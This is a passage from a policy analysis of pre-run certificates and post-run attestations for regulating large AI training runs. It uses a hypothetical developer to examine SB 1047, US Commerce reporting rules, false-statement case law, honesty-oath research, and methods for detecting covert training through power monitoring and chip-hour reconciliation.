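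The April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a "hazardous capability", such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. A developer that could rule this out certified its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new state office, and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not had to secure the model, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It also had to file a yearly certification of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. A later draft required this yearly certification to be made under penalty of perjury as well.

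The pre-training certificate was removed from the bill in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gives two reasons. First, developers had to judge a model that did not exist yet. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this was a catch-22, because a company had to decide whether it qualified for the exemption before training the model, but needed to train the model to find out. Second, the committee thought that a bill based on the danger of very large models should not exempt some of them completely.

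That objection is strong against certifying what a model will be able to do, but much weaker against a certificate like Halden's, which covers the number of chips, the dates and the compute budget. California's legislators gave up on certifying predictions about safety, so their decision provides little evidence about certifying plans.

After the June changes, developers still had duties before training. The July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required every developer of a covered model to have a safety protocol and give the Division a copy. But the officer first had to sign within 30 days of the model's release to customers or the public, and then once a year for as long as the model remained in use or available.

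The threat of perjury charges attracted the most heated criticism. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, an article from the think tank Brookings, describes how Y Combinator, which invests in startups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. A perjury conviction in California requires that the person knew the statement was false, but Wiener still removed the perjury penalty from the bill.

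Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents the amendments as concessions to companies, academics and open-source developers. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, so the account is sympathetic to the bill. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division because of worries about bureaucracy, sent the filings to the state's Attorney General and renamed the "certification" a "statement". Calvin notes that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still have applied. Because testing involves trial and error, developers also no longer had to specify their exact tests before training and would instead record them before release. This was the second time the bill's drafters moved a commitment from before training to after it because developers could not know enough in advance.

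The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required the first statement within 30 days of using a model for anything beyond training and evaluation, even inside the company. It also brought the yearly outside audits forward from 2028 to 2026, but it made the penalties much weaker. The Attorney General could seek a fine based on the cost of training only if a violation caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety. If Halden's chips cost $2 an hour each to rent, HM-7's training would cost about $139 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation would be 10% of that, or about $14 million. The Attorney General could not have sought this fine for a false statement that harmed nobody and created no imminent risk, but could have asked a court for an injunction.

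The July and final versions would have been poor tools for finding covert runs, because the officer's duty to sign depended on what the company did with a finished model. If Halden had secretly trained a second model and left the weights in storage, a statement about that model would never have come due. The April draft avoided this gap by requiring either the certificate before training or the yearly certification, whether or not anyone used the model. Under the later versions, one could still argue that the yearly statement for HM-7 was false, because it covered compliance with the whole section of the law and Halden had trained the secret model without giving the state a safety protocol. But the statement's required contents all concern the model in use. If a treaty is meant to make an officer deny that other runs took place, the form should include that denial, as Halden's does with "They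 carried out no other run."

Both houses passed the bill by 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objects to regulating models by their size and cost. He argues that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model in a risky setting. He does not mention the officer's statement, so the veto is not evidence that annual attestation is unworkable. His argument is relevant to any treaty with a compute threshold, whether companies file before training or after it.

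### The Commerce Department's quarterly reports

While California was debating SB 1047, the US Commerce Department was working on a national system covering both past and planned activity. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told the department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop very capable models. The department sent a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024).

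A company would have to notify BIS of any training run of more than 10^26 operations that it had carried out or planned to carry out within six months, and of any very large computing cluster it had acquired or built. Notifications would be due 15 days after the end of each calendar quarter. BIS would then send questions about security, safety tests and who held the model's weights, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions.

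The six-month forecast could give BIS plenty of warning. If Halden had decided by October 2026 to plan HM-7 as a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, BIS would have learned of it four and a half months before training began. If Halden had decided only on 16 January 2027, its next notification would have been due on 15 April, six weeks into the run. But Halden actually budgeted exactly 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the rule covered only runs above that figure, so it would have had nothing to report until it noticed in March that the chips were running faster than planned.

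The proposal was less clear about past activity. BIS explained that the reports would cover the quarter that had just ended as well as plans for the next six months, but the paragraph of the rule that sets the timing asks companies to identify only what they have planned for the next six months. Suppose a company with a huge cluster decides on a run on 20 April, starts it on 1 May and finishes in a week. By 15 July the run is no longer a plan, so that paragraph does not cover it. Another paragraph applies to any company that "engages in" such a run, so BIS would probably have prevailed if a company had disputed its duty to report the run. Still, a treaty should explicitly require companies to report completed runs.

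For each of the seven quarters after a company reported something, it would have to email an affirmation if it had no large runs or clusters to report. After Halden's report for the second quarter of 2027, when HM-7 ended, the last of the seven affirmations would be due on 15 April 2029. BIS did not ask for an officer's signature on any of them.

A company that had never reported anything would not owe nil declarations, so a developer that hid its first large run could stay silent, as it could under a system of pre-run certificates. BIS set this limit because its definition of a "covered U.S. person" included every American citizen, and it could not practically require four emails a year from each of them.

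Chip ownership would make a better dividing line. At 40% utilization, about 800 chips like Halden's could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, and about 3,200 could do it in a quarter. A treaty with a 10^25 FLOP threshold could therefore require an annual attestation from anyone who owned or rented more than 800 such chips, whether or not they had ever trained a model. BIS asked only about much larger clusters, those with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second (roughly 100,000 of Halden's chips), so it would not have asked about Halden's data center.

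President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, refers to the order as repealed. There is no sign that Commerce turned the reporting proposal into a final rule. Companies answered the 2024 survey, but nobody has tested the quarterly cycle or the nil declarations in practice.

### The state laws that exist now

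California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, which took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in its analysis of the bill that these summaries are confidential. It also notes that late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted reasonable, good-faith statements from the ban on misleading ones.

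The quarterly summaries are the closest thing in current American law to a periodic attestation, but they fall short of one. A company summarizes the risk assessments it has done, but it does not list its training runs, and no officer has to state that the summaries cover every model. SB 53 does not require developers to declare training runs, so California has no legal category of undeclared runs.

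New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York has already opened registration for them. Registration helps with attestation because an authority needs to know who should file before it can notice a missing filing.

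A company with a covert training run can meet all of these duties. Suppose Halden publishes an honest framework for HM-7 and has no accidents. It would have no incident to report, and its framework would contain no false statement about the second model in its subsidiary's data center because it would not mention that model.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An outside auditor checking whether a company follows its safety rules might well find a hidden training run by chance, but checking whether the company's list of runs is complete is a different job. For that, the auditor would need the chip logs, the rental invoices, the accounts of every subsidiary,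 and instructions to look for unexplained computing time.

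## What can an officer truthfully sign before a run, and what afterwards?

Halden's certificate for HM-7 gave a compute budget of 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and its close-out report gave a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The officer told the truth both times. The budget was a forecast, which is honest if the signer believed it, while the total was a measurement, which has to match the company's records. When a figure turns out to be wrong, what a prosecutor has to prove depends largely on whether it was a forecast or a measurement.

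### Forecasts, promises and records

In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the English Court of Appeal held company directors liable to a lender for a false statement about their plans. Their prospectus told the public that the loan would pay for improved buildings, horses and vans, and a better supply of fish, but they really needed it for pressing debts. The directors argued that they had only stated an intention. The judges answered that an intention is a fact about the person who has it. Lord Justice Bowen called the state of a man's mind "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though he admitted that it is very difficult to prove. The lender also had to show that the directors knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

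That was a civil claim for damages, but the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, applied similar reasoning to a crime in *United States of America v. Nitin Shah* (1995). Shah's company sold steam irons to the government. In July 1992 he signed a bid certifying that his prices "have not been and will not be knowingly disclosed" to a competitor. The day before, he had suggested to a rival that they swap prices, and a week later he faxed the rival his bid.

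When Shah signed, he had not yet disclosed anything, so the words "have not been" were true. The court upheld his conviction on the words "will not be", because the jury could infer that he already meant to break the promise. It emphasized that breaking a promise is not enough to convict. The judges considered the case close even with a recorded phone call in evidence.

Shah had made a promise about his own conduct, but it is harder to convict someone over a forecast. The Fifth Circuit quotes an earlier decision, *Hartness*, for the principle that "No one can be prosecuted for failing to accurately predict the future." The defendant in *Hartness* still lost, because his projection of a loan applicant's income assumed a full-time job, when anyone could have checked at the time that the applicant was a student working part time.

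In *Mandanici*, a jury convicted a man of lying twice about renovation work, once by estimating its price at $88,000 and once by promising to do it. The appeals court threw out the conviction over the estimate. The evidence showed that he never meant to do the work, but not that he knew it would cost a different amount.

Halden's certificate states, "Its compute budget is 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP." That could be a forecast of what the run will need or a promise not to use more, and after *Mandanici* a defense lawyer would choose whichever reading makes the evidence against the officer weaker. A treaty should require the officer to sign both a forecast and a promise, in separate sentences.

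Statements about the past are simpler. The Fifth Circuit (1993) describes a father and son who bid for a housing project and signed a form certifying that they had no felony convictions. Court records can show whether such a statement is true. The prosecutor still had to prove that each man had made a false statement knowingly and willfully. The trial judge convicted the son but acquitted the father.

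### A run that ended far over budget

Suppose Halden's chief technology officer certifies in March 2028 that the next run, HM-10, will use 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The run starts on 1 May on the usual 30,000 chips, and at 40% utilization it should take 77 days. Instead it ends on 3 September after using 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 63% more than certified.

Better utilization can't explain an overrun of this size. To do that much training in 77 days, the chips would have had to reach 65% of their peak speed, which is above the typical range for language models. Somebody at Halden decided to keep going. What a prosecutor has to prove about that decision depends on what the officer had to sign:

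| Duty | What makes the officer's conduct wrongful | What the prosecutor must prove about the officer's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-run certificate alone | The officer did not believe the budget in March | Disbelief at the moment of signing |
| Certificate with a duty to amend | The plan changed and the officer did not report it | Knowledge of the change, at any time during the run |
| Later attestation | The stated total contradicts the records | Knowledge that the total was false, or recklessness if the law allows it |

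The final total is weak evidence that the certificate was false when the officer signed it. If the researchers extended the run in July because the model was still improving, the March certificate was true. The prosecutor needs evidence from before the signature, such as an internal plan for 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP or training data prepared for a run of that size. Such evidence probably exists. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the European Commission's view that training a large model "takes considerable planning", including allocating compute in advance. But if the researchers hid a bigger plan from the officer, the officer did not lie.

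The company could still face a fine. If the authority approved 8 × 10^25 FLOP and Halden used more, Halden broke the terms of its approval, whatever the officer believed. Under a system that required notification but not approval, the authority would not have this simpler ground for a fine unless the rules made the declared budget binding.

American export law shows how a duty to amend could work. Under BIS's *Part 764*, every certification remains in effect after it is signed. Whoever made it must report any change of "material fact or intention" in writing, immediately after receiving information from which a reasonably prudent person would know that a change has occurred or may occur.

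Under such a rule, the prosecutor does not have to establish what the officer believed in March. If the officer learned of the extension from an email on 20 June, the duty began that day. It began no later than 17 July, when the logged compute passed 8 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming the officer saw the logs. Halden then trained for another 48 days without filing anything.

Under BIS rules, criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison apply only to willful violations, while the provisions on civil fines and loss of export privileges do not mention willfulness. A treaty could make the same distinction. It should also place the duty on the company, since the officer who signed may later leave.

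By the annual attestation in January 2029, Halden has a measured total. If the officer reports 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the statement is true, and anyone who compares it with the certificate will see the overrun. If the officer reports 8 × 10^25, the prosecutor can use the records to prove that the attestation is false, without knowing when anybody made a decision. The run used about 90 million chip-hours, while the reported total would have needed only 56 million.

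The prosecutor must then connect the false figure to the person who signed it, and a chief executive will say that the staff supplied it. The English judges in 1885 treated a reckless statement as dishonest, but the US false-statement law used against Shah requires a "knowing and willful" one. A treaty should specify that recklessness is enough for at least a civil penalty. Otherwise, an officer is safer not looking at the logs. An officer who also has to describe the checks behind the attestation will find it harder to plead ignorance.

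Even measured totals have some uncertainty. If Halden attested to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP for HM-10, the figure would be about 15% too low, which is within the 30% error that the Commission accepts, and Halden could blame its estimate of utilization. The attestation should give chip-hours as well as FLOP, because a company can count the hours its chips were assigned to a run much more exactly than the operations they performed.

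Halden's sample attestation also ends with the sentence "All of their training complied with the treaty rules." This is partly a legal opinion. An officer could sincerely but wrongly count HM-8's two training stages as separate runs. SB 53's exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements covers large developers' claims about complying with their own safety frameworks (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The same exemption would suit Halden's sentence about compliance. It should give little protection to an officer who understates chip-hours, because ignoring the company's own logs could hardly be reasonable.

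### Declaring a purpose

A certificate's statement of purpose is much harder to use against anyone than its compute budget, although courts do punish lies about purpose. Bowen thought that anyone lending money first asks what the money is for. The Fifth Circuit cites a man who bought surplus government wheat after certifying that he would feed it to livestock or poultry, when he intended to use it for something else. His stated purpose was narrow enough that an inspector could check whether animals had eaten the wheat.

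Halden stated that the purpose of HM-7 was "to pre-train a general-purpose language model." It is hard to think of a later use that would contradict this. A Commission consultation document hosted by the think tank Open Future (2025) describes general-purpose models as usable for a variety of tasks and as a basis for many other AI systems. The same weights could be used in a homework helper or a tool for finding security flaws.

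A vaguer statement of purpose is even harder to challenge. Bowen noted that a mere suggestion of "possible purposes" for part of the money would not have supported the lender's claim. If Halden wrote that HM-10 "may support research, commercial products and other applications", the officer could truthfully sign with almost any use in mind.

A company can also honestly change its purpose. Halden might train a model for office work, discover in testing that it is unusually good at biology, and sell it to drug companies. The certificate would still be a true account of what the company intended in March. But people who lied from the start will also say they changed their minds. A defendant in one of the cases cited in *Shah* made that claim about a home-loan application and lost, but only because other evidence suggested otherwise.

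Purpose is easier to verify for a narrow model. The guidelines that PPC Land quotes give speech transcription as an example of a task too narrow to make a model general-purpose. If Halden certified a transcription model, officials could test whether the finished model also wrote software. For a general-purpose run, officials would learn more about its purpose from concrete facts: the kind of training, the categories of data, and any customer who has commissioned the model. An officer could also certify that the company has no current plan to train the model on, say, data about dangerous viruses. If an internal plan from the previous week included that data, the statement would be false when signed.

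### Does signing first make people more honest?

The timing of a signature could also affect whether people lie. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues published three experiments in which people seemed to report more honestly if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, rather than at the bottom. In the first, 101 students did a puzzle task, then claimed their pay and travel expenses on a mock tax form, and the second was similar, with 60 students. The third used forms from 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles, or 10%, which looked like honesty because drivers have a reason to understate their mileage to an insurer.

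Governments began redesigning forms around this result, but later experiments did not reproduce it. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new experiments with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing first. One of the six repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. The original effect on claimed performance was very large, at about one standard deviation, and the new one was 0.04 standard deviations. All five of the original researchers co-wrote the new paper. It also reports that the odometer readings of the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed.

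In 2021 the blog Data Colada, working with a group of anonymous researchers, showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The mileages were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000, with none higher, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around a middle value. No customer seemed to have rounded their mileage in the experiment, and half of the customer records were near-copies of the other half in a different font. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021. Data Colada later questioned the first laboratory experiment too, in the post *Clusterfake*.

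Even a real effect would have had little to do with pre-run certificates, because the students in the laboratory experiments had already finished their task when they signed. The experiments compared signing at two places on one form. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* (2025), is a closer test. In it, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their earnings for a 35% "tax" that went to the Red Cross. They could cheat by reporting too little. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of 21 honesty oaths or to no oath, and placed the oath either before the sorting task or just before the report.

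People without an oath reported 82.3% of their earnings on average, compared with 86.2% for those with one. Ten of the 21 oaths made a statistically significant difference of 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath named exactly what people were about to report, their "final income from the sorting task". It cut the lost tax from 21.9% to 11.6%. However, no oath did significantly better than a plain promise of honest information once Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

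The result slightly favors signing later. People who took the oath just before reporting declared 87.4%, compared with 85.0% for those who took it before the task. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference this small would not matter in practice.

A corporate officer's situation is very different from this game. The average player earned 49 pence and could gain about 17 pence by evading all the tax. Nobody audited the reports or punished liars, and each player knew the true figure. Halden's chief executive has lawyers, faces penalties, may have a run worth more than $100 million to protect, and relies on other people's numbers. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* tested people closer to that role, though they were not yet managers. A truth-telling oath cut the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, but the evidence for that overall drop was weak (p = 0.070).

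In one trial with real businesses, vendors to the US government declared higher median sales after officials added a signature box at the top of a form, according to Kristal and colleagues. The old form had no signature, so the trial is mild evidence for requiring one but not for placing it early. A treaty's designers should choose the timing for other reasons. They could borrow the specific wording used in the oath experiments, which costs nothing and also helps prosecutors.

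### Which facts belong in which statement

An officer can be held to facts that exist on the day of signing. Before a run, these include more than one might think, because plans leave documents behind. Here is a better certificate for HM-10:

> **Pre-run certificate.** I certify that run HM-10 has not started. The company's approved plan, dated 20 March 2028 and attached, gives it 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or 56 million chip-hours. I expect the run to stay within that budget, and I know of no plan to use more. The company will obtain an amended certificate before it exceeds the budget.
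> *Signed 27 March 2028*

The certificate still contains a forecast and a promise, but most of it states present facts. If a second plan for 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP was in the officer's inbox on 27 March, the prosecutor can point to a false statement of fact without having to prove what the officer expected of the run.

The remaining items divide as follows:

| Subject | Before the run | After the run |
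|---|---|---|
| Compute | Planned FLOP and chip-hours, with the calculation | Chip-hours used, and FLOP with the method of estimation |
| Dates and place | Planned dates, site, and whether training has begun | Actual dates and every site used |
| Purpose | Kind of training, data categories, any known customer | Data actually used, and uses of the model so far |
| Safety | Tests the company plans to run | Tests it ran, and their results |
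| Other runs | Those in progress on the day | Every run in the period, with a statement that the list is complete |

The signed part of the certificate should not include predictions of the model's capabilities, for the same reasons California dropped them from SB 1047. Reviewers can still ask for these predictions as unsigned estimates. The statement that a list of runs is complete belongs mainly in the attestation, because no officer can honestly vouch in March for what the company will do by December.

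Halden could link the two documents by borrowing from American rules for private imaging satellites. *Routine compliance and monitoring* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a satellite operator to certify every year that each material fact in its license remains accurate. If a fact is no longer accurate, the operator must supply the correct one, explain the discrepancy and ask how to fix it. Halden's attestation could likewise list every certificate from the past year, with the planned and actual figures side by side and a reason for each difference. An officer who had lied about HM-10's budget in March would then have to invent and sign a false explanation in January.

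## Which timing makes a covert run more likely to be caught?

If Halden hides a run in the data center that its subsidiary rents, the authority will learn of it from an inspection, a count of chips, a power meter, an intelligence service or an employee, not from a certificate or an attestation. Officials can then compare that evidence with Halden's filings. The comparison matters because an inspector would see racks of busy chips in any lawful data center too.

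The filing rules also determine when a hidden run becomes a breach. Suppose inspectors find the subsidiary's run on 20 April, in its third week. If the treaty requires a certificate before every run, they can check the register that afternoon, find no certificate for the run and order a halt. If it requires only an annual attestation, the company can reply that it planned to list the run next January, as Iran argued in 2009 that it did not yet have to declare its enrichment plant near Qom. The company might be breaking another rule, such as a ban on runs above a certain size, but it would not yet have broken its duty to report.

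Certificates are therefore more useful for catching a covert run while it is in progress. Attestations become more useful later, when people who know about the finished run can contradict what an officer signed. How much each helps depends on how long the run takes, how well officials can interpret suspicious signs, and whether the run happens in a data center they know about.

### How soon a filing falls due

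A certificate is due before a run starts, so a run without one is in breach as soon as it begins. With an attestation, the delay between the start of the run and a breach depends on when in the year the run starts. The example run lasts 96 days, and we assume the developer is equally likely to start it on any day of the year.

Suppose the treaty requires a quarterly attestation, due 15 days after each quarter ends, that lists every run begun in that quarter. The attestation falls due before the 96-day run ends if the run starts in the last 81 days of the quarter, which is about 89% of cases because an average quarter has about 91 days. With an annual attestation due 90 days after the year ends, this happens only if the run starts in the last six days of December, which is about 2% of cases. The one-month deadline in Halden's treaty would raise this to about 18%. An attestation that covers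 only completed runs never falls due in time to stop one.

On average, the quarterly attestation falls due 61 days into the run, which leaves 35 days to stop it. The annual one falls due almost six months after the run has ended. Both figures depend heavily on the length of the run:

| Length of run | Example | Quarterly attestation due before the end | Annual attestation due before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
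| 7 days | The largest data center of December 2025 | Never | Never |
| 29 days | 100,000 chips | 15% | Never |
| 48 days | 30,000 chips at twice the speed | 36% | Never |
| 96 days | 30,000 chips | 89% | 2% |
| 137 days | A slow covert run at today's pace of progress | Always | 13% |
| 740 days | A slow covert run under a strict treaty | Always | Always |

A developer with a very large data center can finish a training run before even a quarterly attestation is due. For a run that fast, the authority gets a date it can act on only if the developer files before starting.

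But a developer that wants to hide may have to train more slowly. Parshall notes that satellites can readily spot facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, and Halden's 30,000 chips draw close to 50. Smaller sites are less visible but have less computing power. A run also can't sensibly last too long, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will eventually overtake it. Parshall puts the longest sensible run at about four and a half months at today's pace of progress, and about two years under a treaty that slows progress down. Over two years, a developer would have to sign seven or eight false quarterly attestations if each one had to list every run in progress.

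Each of these percentages is the chance that an attestation falls due while someone could still stop the run. A developer hiding a run will probably sign a false attestation, so officials still need evidence from another source.

### Turning a suspicion into a violation

A simple model shows how a register of approved runs could help officials use that evidence. It gives the chance of catching a run before it is complete:

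P = 1 − exp(−λT)

T is the length of the run in days. λ (lambda) is the average number of times per day that officials would confirm a violation, which equals the number of suspicious signals per day multiplied by the share that officials confirm as violations. The formula assumes that signals arrive independently and at a steady rate.

Nobody has measured these inputs for AI training, so the values below are assumptions:

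| | Without a register | With a register |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious signals | One per 60 days | One per 60 days |
| Share resolved as violations | 20% | 60% |
| λ | 0.0033 per day | 0.01 per day |
| P for a 96-day run | 27% | 62% |

In this model, the register helps officials use the signals they already have but doesn't produce more of them. Suppose an electric utility reports that the subsidiary's data center has been drawing an unusually steady load since March. Without a register, officials have to ask what the chips are doing, and the company can say that they are serving users or training a model it will report later. With a register, officials can ask which certificate covers the load. The company can still say that the chips are serving users, but it can no longer say that it will report a training run later.

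*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that after an ambiguous signal, officials could ask for clarification, investigate one site closely, demand more intrusive checks than the treaty normally allows and, in extreme cases, order a temporary shutdown. Shutting down an honest company is expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing Halden's 30,000 chips would waste about $1.4 million a day. Officials who can first check a register should shut down honest companies less often, so they may also be willing to act sooner.

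The register adds nothing if officials can recognize a violation without it. If the treaty requires companies to declare every large cluster, and inspectors find 5,000 AI chips in a supposed furniture warehouse, the cluster is illegal whatever the chips are doing. Officials also don't need the register to recognize a violation when a run is plainly above a treaty's absolute ban. In such cases the share of resolved signals is the same in both columns, and so is P. At 20%, P stays at 27%.

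The register also can't help with a run that nobody notices. At one signal every 60 days, about a fifth of 96-day runs would produce no signal, so even perfect use of the register would catch only about 80% of them. With only one signal a year, P would be 5% without a register and 15% with one.

If officials need 30 days to investigate a signal, only signals from the first 66 days of the run are useful, and P falls to 20% without a register and 48% with one. With no such delay, P would be 2% without a register and 7% with one for a one-week run, and 92% and above 99% for a two-year run. The register therefore makes the most difference to runs that last a few months.

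### What power meters can detect

Thousands of chips work in step to train a large model. They calculate at high power, exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a data center's electricity supply could detect this rhythm. They used simulated power data because they had no measurements from a large facility.

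When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs from five-minute recordings. They set it to raise a false alarm in 1% of recordings of innocent work. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a data center doing only innocent work would set it off about three times a day. They therefore also tested a rule that combined the recordings over a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for the whole run.

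Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Against the most effective disguise, the combined rule caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. If the chance of detection had stayed constant after the first hour, as the formula above assumes, the rule would have caught 97% within six hours. It did worse because some runs were easy to spot and others were almost undetectable. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the rule would probably not have raised an alarm however long the meter ran. Real covert runs will probably vary in the same way, so the formula is too optimistic about catching long runs by careful developers.

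In a small training experiment, however, the most effective disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. If a large run had the same overhead, the 96-day example would take about 185 days on the same chips, so a quarterly attestation would always fall due before it ended.

The meter detects the rhythm of training, but some innocent work has a similar rhythm. Even if officials are sure that a reading comes from training, they still have to know whether the training is allowed. The reading is a strong sign of a violation if the site has declared only that it serves users, but officials learn very little from it if the site has an approved run. They therefore need the declaration before they take the reading, or at least before they have to decide whether to intervene.

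*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a more direct way to use a declaration, which is to record the current a chip draws during its declared work and then monitor the chip for departures from that recording. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which an operator switched between serving users and hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate, separate monitors on each of Halden's 30,000 chips would raise about 3,400 false alarms an hour. Officials would have to combine the readings, as Kimpson and colleagues did.

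If the operator was already training when it recorded its supposedly declared work, the monitor could also miss later training without raising any alarms. An early declaration can mislead officials for months if nobody checks it at the start, so inspectors should make the recording themselves or be present when the company makes it.

### Reconciling chip-hours

In a data center that officials know about, they can also look for a covert run by subtraction:

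unexplained chip-hours = capacity − certified runs − other logged work

Suppose Halden opens a second data center with 100,000 chips of the same type and uses 30,000 of them for a certified run throughout a 91-day quarter.

| | Chip-hours | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 218 million | Counting the chips |
| Certified run | 66 million | Pre-run certificate, then usage logs |
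| Other logged work | 130 million | Attestation after the quarter |
| Unexplained | 22 million | Subtraction |

At 40% utilization, 22 million chip-hours are enough for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the treaty's threshold. Much of that time may have an innocent explanation, since chips break down and sit idle between jobs. But a run at the threshold needs only 7 million chip-hours, so Halden would have to find records for at least another 15 million before officials could rule out such a run.

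Reconciliation needs both certificates before launch and attestations afterwards. Certificates alone would give officials no figure for the 130 million chip-hours of other work. If Halden only had to file attestations, it could wait until it knew how many hours it had to hide, then report the covert run's hours as part of an honest run. The certificate makes this harder because it fixes the honest run's budget in advance.

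Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a similar process. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips have done, a verifier repeats some of the work to check the registry, and the data center then shows that too few chip-hours are left for a violation. They think this last step is difficult with most methods of classifying what chips are doing. Repeating the work also requires a computing facility that both sides trust with their secrets, and no such facility exists yet.

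A company that plans to cheat can also overstate in advance how many chip-hours a run will need. Suppose Halden certifies a run of 10^26 FLOP and states that its chips will reach 30% utilization, when it expects 40%. It can then claim 93 million chip-hours for a run that needs 69 million. The difference is enough to hide another run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP while keeping the attestation consistent with the certificate.

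One solution from Baker and colleagues is to credit a company only with the chip-hours that an efficient run would need. If officials assume 50% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP accounts for only 56 million chip-hours, whatever the company claims. But an honest company that reaches only 40% would then have 14 million chip-hours it couldn't explain, enough for two runs at the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilization that companies can reach in practice and giving them technical help to reach it. Officials could also estimate the number of operations from power use, or check that the pattern of power use over time matches the declared work. None of these methods is ready to use with small margins of error.

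Baker and colleagues also point out that a developer could combine several violations, each too small to notice. They suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit. For Halden's new site, that would mean searching for runs of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would require accounting for more than 98% of the quarter's chip-hours.

The length of the accounting period also matters. A quarterly calculation could come too late to stop a fast run, since the site's 100,000 chips could use 22 million chip-hours in just over nine days. A weekly calculation would make such a run obvious. The site has about 17 million chip-hours a week, so a run at the threshold would use 41% of one week's capacity. If the same run were spread evenly over the quarter, it would use only 3% of each week's capacity, which could easily be mistaken for idle time or ordinary errors. Officials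 should therefore calculate the remainder every week and also keep a running total for the year.

That would require more frequent data than either an attestation or a certificate provides. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which predates Belfield's list of pre-training information, proposed that auditors of the largest data centers receive ongoing, anonymized usage reports. In one version, an auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that returns the solution late may be busy with an undisclosed run. The auditor does not learn what the chip is calculating. Inspectors could later check the reports against what they find at the site. Belfield combines this with a duty to notify the government before a large run, and would have officials halt runs whose developers did not give notice.

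### Known data centers and hidden ones

Subtraction works only if officials know the capacity. Baker and colleagues separate the use of known data centers from the existence of hidden ones, because a complete account of the known centers is no evidence about whether others exist. They argue that a cheating developer will exploit the weakest check, so a treaty is only about as strong as that check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also separates covert projects from the use of declared chips in its catalog of 28 verification mechanisms.

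Hidden capacity is probably the weakest point. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the data centers for only 15% of the total. That search covered only large facilities, and a government with legal powers could do much better. But about 3.4 million of the chips belong to smaller companies and unknown owners outside China, and Halden's 30,000 chips would be less than 1% of those.

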